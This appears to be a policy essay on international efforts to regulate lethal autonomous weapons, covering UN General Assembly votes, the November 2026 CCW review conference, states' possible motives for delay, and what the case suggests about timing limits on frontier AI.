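Armed forces openly discuss their use of automatic missile defences, terminal guidance and software that proposes targets. US officials credited Maven with a large role in the air campaign against Iran. Judging by this openness, all three practices are already normal for the forces that use them.

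By contrast, neither Ukraine nor Russia has officially said that its drones choose people to attack. Ukraine's official policy keeps a person in the decision, and the claim about the test near Chasiv Yar came from a developer, not a ministry. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (September 2026) stated as fact that countries already use weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. That is true of older weapons such as ships' guns, but a news report doesn't show that any government has acknowledged using drones this way.

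#### Protest and the UN votes

Austria has put a resolution on autonomous weapons before the UN General Assembly every year since 2023. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 member states, votes first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The table gives the votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Share of Assembly votes in favour |
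|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 91% |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 90% |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 93% |

In October 2026 the First Committee passed another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the committee a year earlier, though this does not show whether opposition also grew.

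Support for UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons has hardly changed during three years in which drones with autonomous functions spread quickly. Yes votes in the full Assembly rose from 152 to 166, in large part because more states attended. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that five states, including Botswana and Grenada, added their yes votes between the committee vote and the Assembly vote in 2024. Support stayed between 90 and 93 percent of all votes cast.

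The list of opponents changed more. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the 2023 resolution in the full Assembly, and that China, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists those three as opponents again in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel and the United States. The United States had previously voted in favour, and Israel had abstained.

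States close to the war in Ukraine did not move steadily towards accepting the weapons. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained on the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2025 only Poland among them abstained, and none voted against. The choice of forum may explain part of the change, since the 2024 resolution set up consultations outside the Convention, which some governments may have disliked for reasons unrelated to the weapons.

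A yes vote also commits a government to little. In 2025 the Assembly asked the Convention's parties to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". It did not start negotiations or ask anyone to give up a weapon. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the text modest and regretted that it ordered no further consultations. A government could vote for it and still buy loitering munitions. Although the votes are good evidence that concern has not faded, they give little reason to think states would obey a ban.

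Counts of states that want a treaty are more demanding, though they measure different things.

| Date | States | Position counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 22 | Call for a ban before the weapons are in use |
| January 2021 | 30 | Call for a ban, in China's case only on use |
| January 2024 | More than 100 | Consider a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary |
| September 2025 | 42 | Ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft |
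| September 2026 | More than 70 | Support the draft as a basis for negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 | Support a legally binding instrument |

Bode and Huelss give the two earliest counts, and Human Rights Watch gives the one from January 2024. The 42 states of 2025 compare most clearly with the more than 70 in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), since both counts concern the same draft. The 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the review conference. The January 2024 count is larger but was not limited to a single conference, so the difference does not mean that support has fallen. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) similarly reported that about 100 nations backed the move, while the United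 States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

The ninety-eight states that want a treaty are just over half of the UN's members, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to reach its tipping point. But a state can want a treaty without having adopted the norm, and the states that matter most to such a treaty are not among the ninety-eight. Finnemore and Sikkink's model therefore explains both why the campaign has so much support and why that support has not produced a cascade.

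In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal for rules on autonomous weapons, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree urgently on a treaty. On 30 November all parties in the Austrian parliament's foreign affairs committee voted for a ban, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026).

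Some of this protest concerns drones in general. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) links the call for a treaty to drone attacks in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere, though many of those drones probably had human pilots. Anger about drones can keep autonomous weapons on the agenda, but it can also hide a loss of interest in the narrower question of whether a person or a machine chose the target. Reactions to individual attacks would be a better measure of that interest, for example whether governments condemned how a drone selected its victims or only the killing.

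#### Official language

Britain is the best example of softer language. In August 2017 its defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do then. A weapon that searched for targets by following programmed rules would count only as automated, so Britain could promise not to develop armed autonomous aircraft and still develop much of what other governments called autonomous. Bode and Huelss called the promise a weak moratorium. Britain has since accepted the phrase "meaningful human control", a step toward stricter language.

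China also kept more freedom of action for itself. At the 2016 review conference, it supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers but did not define the weapons it had in mind. Its later definition excluded much of what armies were already doing.

Bode told Ruigrok that American officials were at first sceptical of any new regulation, became more open to voluntary principles under President Biden, and have since turned back towards deregulation. Autonomous functions were spreading throughout, so battlefield use alone does not easily explain why official language became more open under Biden. A change of president explains it better, as it does the American votes at the UN.

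The expert group's new mandate of November 2026 was softer than most states wanted, mainly because Russia could veto a stronger one. The softer wording is therefore poor evidence that most states have changed their minds about the weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose statements don't require consensus, called them "morally repugnant" in 2019 and "merciless" in 2026.

#### Buyers and legal reviews

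Rising sales of loitering munitions are weak evidence that autonomous targeting is becoming normal, since buyers may intend a person to pick every target. A purchase would be stronger evidence if the army had asked for a weapon that could select targets without human approval, or paid extra for that feature. Tender documents, acceptance tests and training contracts could show whether it had.

Legal reviews of new weapons could show whether target selection by software has become routine. It would have if lawyers first treated it as a serious problem and later approved it with a standard paragraph. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, and several countries outside the protocol, including the United States, also conduct reviews. However, governments seldom publish them.

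The Pentagon exempts supervised defensive systems from its additional policy review, which suggests that American officials regard them as ordinary. The exemptions do not cover lethal weapons that select people as targets. If the updated directive let those weapons through the usual procurement process, that would be stronger evidence of normalization than even a large number of drone sales.

### When a government or manufacturer denies it

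Denials are the hardest case to interpret. After the UN panel's report on Libya, STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the weapon could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. This might mean that the norm against autonomous attacks still has force, because a company that saw nothing wrong with them would have less reason to deny them. The denial might also reassure the public while armies get used to such attacks.

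International law gives some support to the first reading. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it but defends itself by appealing to the rule's own exceptions. A false denial can have a similar effect, since it implies that the act would need an excuse. But the court was discussing what states say about the law, not whether they obey it, and a rule protects no one if no state follows it.

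The effect of a denial depends on what the speaker denies. "An operator chose the target" is a factual claim that evidence could disprove, but "This weapon is not autonomous" may only be a claim about definitions, like Britain's in 2017. Unlike a factual denial, a new definition can lower the standard without anyone lying.

How governments respond to a disproved denial reveals more about a norm's strength than the denial itself. Syria denied using chlorine, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found its air force responsible for several attacks, and in 2021 the chemical weapons treaty's members suspended Syria's right to vote. Other governments still enforced the norm even though it had not stopped Syria.

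The US government came to defend targeted killing after first opposing it. In 2001 the US ambassador to Israel publicly opposed Israeli killings of suspected militants and called them extrajudicial. The United States then began its own drone strikes, and for years officials seldom acknowledged them, which hid the change in what the government was prepared to justify. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, openly defended the strikes as legal, ethical and wise.

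If the norm against autonomous weapons still holds, it should have practical consequences. A manufacturer that takes it seriously might remove the autonomous mode, lock it or keep records of who approved each strike. An army might punish a crew that used the mode without permission, and customers might cancel orders. If the manufacturer changes only its brochure, or the army moves from denying that it used the mode to saying that its use was legal, the original denial probably concealed that the norm was weakening.

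STM's record is some evidence that the norm against autonomous weapons is eroding, but it is not decisive. The company probably changed its brochures but not its technology, and by 2026 it was promoting autonomous attack again. However, it has not claimed that its drones chose people to kill in a war.

In Ukraine, orders and training manuals would be the most useful evidence of whether the official rule still restrains the army. They could show whether a commander needs special permission before sending out drones in what their developer called "Terminator mode", and must explain afterwards why it was necessary. If drone crews can instead select that mode routinely, the rule exists only in the ministry's statements.

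## Whether delay was a deliberate strategy

Russia has deliberately obstructed the Geneva talks, and the United States has worked openly to keep any result non-binding. The most likely reason is that both want to stay free to build and use weapons they may need later. No public document shows that either government stalled to make autonomous weapons seem normal, although the delay may have had that effect. An earlier treaty would probably have changed little in the wars described above, because some belligerents were outside the Convention and most of the weapons would have stayed legal.

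### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Strategic delay means slowing a negotiation on purpose because time improves one's position. If armies use a weapon widely enough in the meantime, other governments may stop thinking of it as something to ban. A government may also delay only to avoid commitments until it knows which weapons it needs, without caring whether others come to accept them. Delay for this reason can still make the weapons seem normal as a side effect.

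Talks can also be slow without anyone intending to delay them. Governments may sincerely disagree about definitions and law, or the consensus rule may slow every subject that comes before the Convention.

| Explanation | Expected statements | Expected conduct in meetings | Response to weaker rules | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to normalize the weapons | Officials describe the weapons as ordinary and defend their use | Resists any text that treats the weapons as a special problem | Refuses even voluntary rules if they carry a stigma | Stalls hardest while its forces are introducing the weapons |
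| Delay to keep options open | Officials call new rules premature or unnecessary | Resists deadlines and binding language | Accepts vague or voluntary rules | Resists before it has the weapons, and continues afterwards |
| Honest disagreement | Officials make the same specific legal points for years | Proposes wording, and drops objections once others meet them | Accepts rules that match its legal view, even binding ones | No link to weapons programmes |
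| Slow procedure | Delegates of all kinds complain about the process | Small objections from many states add up | Everyone settles for the least that all can accept | Other subjects move just as slowly |

Most of what happens in Geneva does not show whether a state is delaying to keep its options open or to normalize the weapons. Suppose an observer thinks Russia is twice as likely to have the first motive as the second, and that it would veto negotiations 90 percent of the time in either case. After a veto, the odds are still two to one. They would change much more if an official publicly defended drones that choose their own victims.

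### The November 2026 conference

The Convention's 128 parties had competing plans for the expert group's next mandate when the seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the main proposals with the mandate the parties adopted.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
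| Two-year plan in the conference documents | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states argued that delegates should settle their remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. About a dozen states backed their one-year deadline, and a clear majority at first supported a protocol by 2028.

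France and Germany had already moved towards negotiations. They and 42 other states said in the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland that the expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for the next step. Britain, the third large military power in western Europe, did not sign.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once, without ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The proposed schedule fits poorly with the argument about speed. The seven states wanted a draft treaty within a year, whereas the United States wanted about three years for the first version of a non-binding text.

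#### The dispute over observers

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was about when observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, could speak. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

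Russia had made the same objection the week before, at two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, and both ended without an agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes Russia's conditions. Observers could speak only in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany, Britain, Panama and the United States also objected.

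The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. They also dropped the opening part of their final declaration and did not formally review how the Convention was working. They still spent most of the week on the mandate for autonomous weapons, so the dispute over observers disrupted their work less than the later dispute over wording did.

#### The last night

By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the majority's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Løvold reports how it shrank from there:

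- On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, since the Convention is already a framework with protocols attached.
- During the evening and night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that the parties would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
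- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said whether the instrument would be binding.
- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The talks ended just before 5:00, according to The Guardian, whose report Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises.

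Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the last sessions took place in private. But The Guardian also reported that Russian objections had decided the outcome, and the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", though neither he nor the final document named them.

#### The mandate and the reactions to it

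The expert group must now write an instrument that explains which laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. It will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. In 2028 it is to report to the parties and recommend a legal form for the text, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

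This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the 2023 decision, which CCW (2025) quotes, also left the instrument's legal status open, so three years of work did not settle it. The new recommendation also needs consensus, and Russia or the United States could block it in 2028.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Thöni told AFP that the next two years should clarify which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). That reading is generous, since delegates had just removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text. Tired negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing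 and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work (*Killer robots*, 2026).

ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but saw the majority's support for negotiations as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow"; his country had wanted a protocol within a year.

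### Whether honest disagreement explains the delay

For years, delegates could say with good reason that they did not know what they were supposed to regulate. That became harder to say in December 2025, when the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed on how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system, on the condition that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The group adopted a definition in September 2026, and the review conference endorsed it. Russia and the United States did not then become more willing to negotiate, although they should have if definitions had been the main obstacle.

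Disagreement about the law is harder to dismiss, because a government can sincerely believe that the existing rules are sufficient and that a special treaty would create confusion about weapons it did not mention. The drafts of November 2026 offer a rough test of whether this was the only objection. By Thursday the disputed text said that a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". A government that objected only because it considered the law adequate would give up little by accepting such a protocol, yet neither Russia nor the United States accepted a binding version.

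States accused of delay could argue that codifying a rule always changes it a little. A general duty to take precautions leaves a commander room for judgment, but a protocol might turn it into a fixed limit on how long a drone may search. This worry is reasonable, but it is very close to wanting to keep their options open.

The weaker text of 2:00 on Saturday is a better test for Russia because it was not clearly binding. A government that thinks existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons should be able to accept the word "prohibitions" in such a text, but Russia reportedly could not.

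The expert group's September report supports the same conclusion. It recommends that states limit the types of target, duration and area of an attack, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on any prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on documents and three sources, that American and Russian diplomats had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. Delegates who merely disagreed would probably propose other wording as well as deletions, but the public accounts mention few proposals for other wording.

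### Whether the consensus rule explains it

The Convention is slow on other subjects too. Its parties discussed anti-vehicle mines for years and never agreed on a protocol. In 2011 they failed to adopt one on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Most of the states that blocked it supported a strict ban and thought the text would weaken a treaty they had already concluded elsewhere. The Guardian's statement that the Convention has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years is nearly right. The parties adopted a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing up explosives after a war.

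Smaller features of the process also slowed the talks. The 2023 mandate was the first to give the expert group three years, as its Dutch chair noted in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Before that, delegates had to keep renegotiating whether and how to continue. The parties' yearly meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW report vol 13 no 5*. Even without bad faith, delegates who need everyone's agreement tend to delete whatever anyone dislikes. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, recorded before the final session that Belgium had warned the expert group against such a "consensus spree".

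The consensus rule did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers. Government experts took up the subject in 1994, and the parties adopted the protocol in October 1995. The rule makes delay easy for a government that wants it, because one or two objectors can stop the majority, but it does not explain why those governments objected.

The majority could also get around the consensus rule by calling a negotiating conference, which takes 65 parties. Under Article 8 of the Convention, as Stop Killer Robots explains, a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General is enough to begin the process, and enough parties already supported negotiations in September 2026. A conference would start talks but might not finish them, because the Convention says that states adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the Convention itself, which was by consensus.

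States that wanted a treaty could have left the talks and negotiated one elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. They stayed for over a decade, mostly because they hoped to include the main military powers. That choice was defensible, but they share some responsibility for the delay. Just before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process.

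### Russia

Russian diplomats have said since at least 2017 that existing law is enough. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In *Statement by Russia*, Vorontsov (2025) assured the UN General Assembly of Moscow's "unwavering commitment" to the Convention. Russia can easily make that commitment because other states cannot outvote it in that forum.

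In March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine began, Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda, so delegates had to talk informally. Russian diplomats complained that sanctions and closed airspace had kept their experts from travelling to Geneva. In the 2026 dispute over observers, Russia again blocked an agenda and cited a grievance that came from the diplomatic consequences of the war.

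Those grievances are probably real. Russia probably would not have blocked two routine meetings about mines and old explosives if its only aim had been to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons. The procedural disputes are therefore weaker evidence of strategic delay than they look. But they could still have been useful to Russia, which gave up nothing it wanted by wasting the conference's first day.

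Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" was unrelated to the EU. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a tactic, because a diplomat who claims to have no authority to concede can hold out while everyone else makes concessions. Even if the delegation really could not agree to negotiations, the Russian government had chosen to send it on those terms, since it had known for three years that the conference would discuss the next mandate.

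Russia's willingness to accept weaker texts is evidence against normalization as the motive. It joined the consensus on the eleven guiding principles of 2019, the September report and the final mandate, all of which treat autonomous weapons as a subject that needs special attention. A government trying to make the weapons seem ordinary would have had reason to oppose even these texts. Russia has also not publicly defended drones that choose their own targets. Its resistance began before its known use of image recognition on attack drones and continued afterward, as one would expect of a government keeping its options open.

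### The United States

At first, American diplomats were open to binding rules on some weapons. In the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), the delegation said it had long supported a binding protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines and still preferred one. On autonomous weapons, it wanted more discussion. *CCW Treaty*, a page of U.S. statements archived in January 2017, recommends that states increase their understanding "rather than trying to decide possible outcomes".

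The argument that governments needed to understand the subject before deciding was reasonable in the early years, when few autonomous weapons existed and diplomats had little technical knowledge. It became less convincing with time. If understanding was all a government needed, it should have been readier to decide after a decade of meetings, but in 2026 the United States asked for another five years.

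The United States did offer an alternative to a treaty. In December 2021 its officials proposed a voluntary code of conduct, and in February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Belgium and Ireland, which also want a treaty. Under the declaration, armed forces should test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons or provide for inspections.

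The declaration is evidence against the idea that the United States wanted no rules at all. American diplomats wrote it and gathered support for it within months, outside the Convention, so no other state could veto it. But it added little to what the Pentagon's own directive already required. The United States tightened that directive's wording on responsible use in January 2023 and promoted similar wording abroad through the declaration in February. In August it announced thousands of new uncrewed systems under the Replicator drone initiative, evidently seeing no conflict with either document.

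Some campaigners see such voluntary texts as a way to draw support away from a treaty. That may have been one purpose, but governments could back both, as Belgium and Ireland did.

The United States comes close to stating its motive openly. It says it prefers a text that states can adjust as military practice changes, which amounts to saying that it wants to keep its options open. It may also be right that rules written in 2027 would soon be out of date. Both reasons lead to the same position, so American statements alone cannot show how much of it is sincere concern about outdated rules and how much is self-interest. The change of president in 2025 hardened the position, but the preference for non-binding rules is older.

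Russia and the United States did not act as a bloc. The United States opposed Russia's conditions on observers, and Russia reportedly held out longest on the last night. The two governments did not need to coordinate to avoid a binding treaty, because the rules let either of them prevent one. The United States could also leave much of the open obstruction to Russia.

### India, Israel and China

India has insisted that the Convention is the right place for the talks and that a binding treaty would be premature. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, so India did not simply stay away or sabotage the process. Its vote against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution is consistent with wanting to keep the talks in a forum where it has a veto, and with concern about the growing drone forces of Pakistan and China.

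Israel has the clearest commercial and military interest in delay, since its companies sold weapons like the Harpy long before the talks began. Its diplomats say that existing law is adequate and that autonomy may help armies follow it. Its officials stress human control more often than they argue that the Harpy's age shows such weapons are already normal. Israel voted against the General Assembly's resolution in October 2026.

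The main evidence on whether China delayed deliberately is its narrow 2018 definition of autonomous weapons. To meet it, a weapon had to be lethal, act without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so China could support a ban on weapons with all five characteristics without giving up any weapon it could lawfully use.

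China, along with everyone else, accepted the much wider definition of September 2026. This suggests that China had not been defending a firm view of what an autonomous weapon is. It could accept a broad definition once that definition prohibited nothing. Its abstention on the October resolution fits a policy of appearing open to rules while avoiding any that would restrict its forces.

### Documents that would settle the question of intent

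| State | Explanation that fits best | Public evidence of intent | Most useful missing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Keeping options open, with the war in Ukraine as a separate reason for obstruction | Strong for deliberate obstruction, weak for any aim of normalizing the weapons | Moscow's instructions to its delegation for November 2026 |
| United States | Keeping options open, with some honest disagreement about law | Strong for avoiding binding rules, none for normalization | The Pentagon's comments on draft negotiating positions |
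| India | Keeping options open | Weak | Defence ministry advice on the 2021 mandate and the 2023 vote |
| Israel | Keeping options open, including weapons it already has | Moderate | Assessments of which Israeli products a treaty would affect |
| China | Keeping options open through a narrow definition | Moderate | Early drafts of the 2018 definition and the military's comments on them |

Such papers could distinguish motives that look identical from outside. If a memo advised diplomats to avoid commitments until engineers had finished testing a certain drone, its author wanted to keep options open. If it advised them to wait because other governments would object less once the drones were in common use, its author was counting on normalization. Instructions listing legal objections and the changes that would resolve them would be evidence of honest disagreement.

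The United States normally reviews classified papers for release after 25 years, so its files from the first meeting in 2014 may stay closed until about 2039. Russia and China may never open theirs. Leaks, court cases and memoirs could provide evidence sooner. Until such evidence appears, the claim that governments stalled in order to normalize the weapons is a guess, because other motives would have produced the same result.

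### What a treaty in 2017 or 2021 would have changed

Delay can do harm whether or not anyone intended it. But it affected the wars described above only if an earlier treaty would have changed how each side fought.

A protocol adopted in November 2017 would have taken effect too late for the offensive in Libya in which Turkish-backed forces may have used the Kargu-2. A protocol to the Convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The blinding laser protocol took effect about two years and nine months after its adoption, and the protocol on explosive remnants took about three years. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2017 would have taken effect between August and November 2020, months after the Libyan offensive. One adopted in December 2021 would have taken effect in late 2024, probably after the ten-drone test near Chasiv Yar.

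The other difficulty is that a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The blinding laser protocol, among the least controversial, had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the Convention itself.

| War | In the Convention at the time | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, which supplied or supported the two sides | Libya |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Israel and Turkey, which supplied Azerbaijan | Armenia and Azerbaijan |
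| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia and Ukraine | Neither belligerent |

In Libya, a treaty could have worked only by stopping suppliers from sending weapons. A UN arms embargo already prohibited them from sending any, but they did so anyway. A government that ignored the Security Council's binding embargo would probably not have withheld a small drone because of a new protocol, especially if it could say that an operator fired the weapon.

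Azerbaijan would have had no obligations under a protocol in 2020, but Israel might have, if it had joined and the protocol had restricted exports. Even then, most proposals would have allowed the sales. Manufacturers said operators chose the targets of all three Israeli models. The Harop's best-known targets were military radars, which the ICRC's rules would permit an autonomous weapon to attack.

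Both sides in Ukraine belong to the Convention, so an earlier treaty would have had its best chance of working there. But Russia would have had to accept the protocol, and it already opposed one in 2017. If Russia had stayed out, Ukraine would have had strong reasons to stay out too. If both had joined and followed the rules, they could still have used terminal guidance, fibre-optic drones and nearly everything else that has made drones important in the war. Those rules would have forbidden what the Ukrainian developer says happened near Chasiv Yar, and perhaps the Russian strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, if software chose the target. They could also have required a drone to break off its attack when jamming throws it off course, which might have saved lives in Kyiv.

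In Gaza and Iran, a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would have changed nothing, because people approved the targets that software had proposed.

An earlier treaty might have mattered more to states that were not at war. Germany, France or Brazil would have designed their drones under its rules, and manufacturers that wanted to sell to them would have had a reason to lock or leave out an autonomous mode. If several of the countries that buy the Kargu had belonged to a treaty by 2021, STM might have had to go beyond changing a sentence in its brochure and prove that an operator chose every target.

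## What the case implies about when to limit frontier AI

The history of autonomous weapons gives some support to the view that governments should agree on limits for frontier AI before companies build the most dangerous systems. Armed forces and manufacturers had more reason to resist a ban once they had the weapons, and the Geneva talks moved more slowly than drone technology. But Russia opposed new rules before its first known use of such weapons, so an earlier start would not have guaranteed a treaty.

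Limits on frontier AI would be easier to check than limits on drones, because few companies can build the most capable models and all of them need large numbers of scarce chips. But more than a billion people already use AI and companies earn money from it, so governments can act before deployment only on abilities that AI does not yet have.

### The argument for early limits

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

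1. States find it easier to agree on limits before anyone uses a technology.
2. Use creates interests and habits that make people resist limits.
3. Talks that need consensus move more slowly than the technology.
4. Frontier AI shares these features.
5. Governments must therefore agree on limits for frontier AI before companies deploy it.

Several writers have compared the two cases, but none sets out this whole chain, which is an inference from their separate points. The online essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* about autonomous weapons comes closest, calling their governance "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do). Electe's company newsletter *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026) predicted seven months before the November conference that the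 treaty would fail, and called the reason the best predictor of how global AI regulation would go. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, describes both sets of talks in his review essay *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), but does not derive a timetable for one from the other.

The claim that early agreement is easier has prominent supporters. The ICRC writes that "taking action early pays off". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least. But early weapons bans have a mixed record, since the ban on blinding lasers held and the ban on gas projectiles collapsed.

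Chesterman makes nearly the opposite claim, that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. States founded the United Nations after the Second World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On this view, people agree to limits because they have seen what happens without them. However, in a statement supporting the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that people may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes with AI. Who is right depends on how bad the first disaster would be. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals might lead to a treaty within a year, but if people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might have no later opportunity to write one.

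The claim about interests and habits is better supported, particularly by the way air defence crews came to rely on their machines. Sympathy for the user can have a similar effect. Chesterman writes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they support its cause. It is uncertain how much Ukraine has used them, but a government that excuses an ally's weapon will find it awkward to call the same weapon unacceptable when an enemy uses it.

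Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots told Fortune (2021) that technology was beginning to outpace the diplomatic talks. Scholars call this the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* uses the case of landmines to argue that waiting for consensus can mean accepting the least ambitious outcome. But the protocol on blinding lasers showed that consensus talks are not always slow.

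Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because limits that are easier to agree on early may still be possible later. The easiest time to agree may also end sooner than the argument implies. Chesterman observes that the more capable states were of deploying autonomous weapons, the less willing they were to accept even non-binding commitments on them. If the same is true of other technologies, the easiest time to agree ends when a state learns to build a technology, before anyone deploys it. The United States and China have already passed that point with frontier AI.

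### The Collingridge dilemma and the case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time people see the need, he argued, change has become slow and expensive. Supporters of early limits point to the difficulty of changing a technology late, while their opponents point to the difficulty of knowing early what needs to change.

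The best reason to wait is that early rules may ban the wrong thing. Chesterman's example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for generative AI in a hurry.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could have had the same fault. A 2014 ban on machines that choose their own targets would not have covered the target-producing software that Israel later used in Gaza. Similarly, a 2023 cap on the computing power used to train AI would have missed a major source of later progress. Since late 2024, companies have also improved their models' results by letting them reason longer about each question.

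A badly aimed rule can be worse than none, because governments may think they have dealt with the problem while companies move their work into whatever the rule leaves out. Correcting the rule then takes another round of negotiations, with opponents who have by then adapted to the old one.

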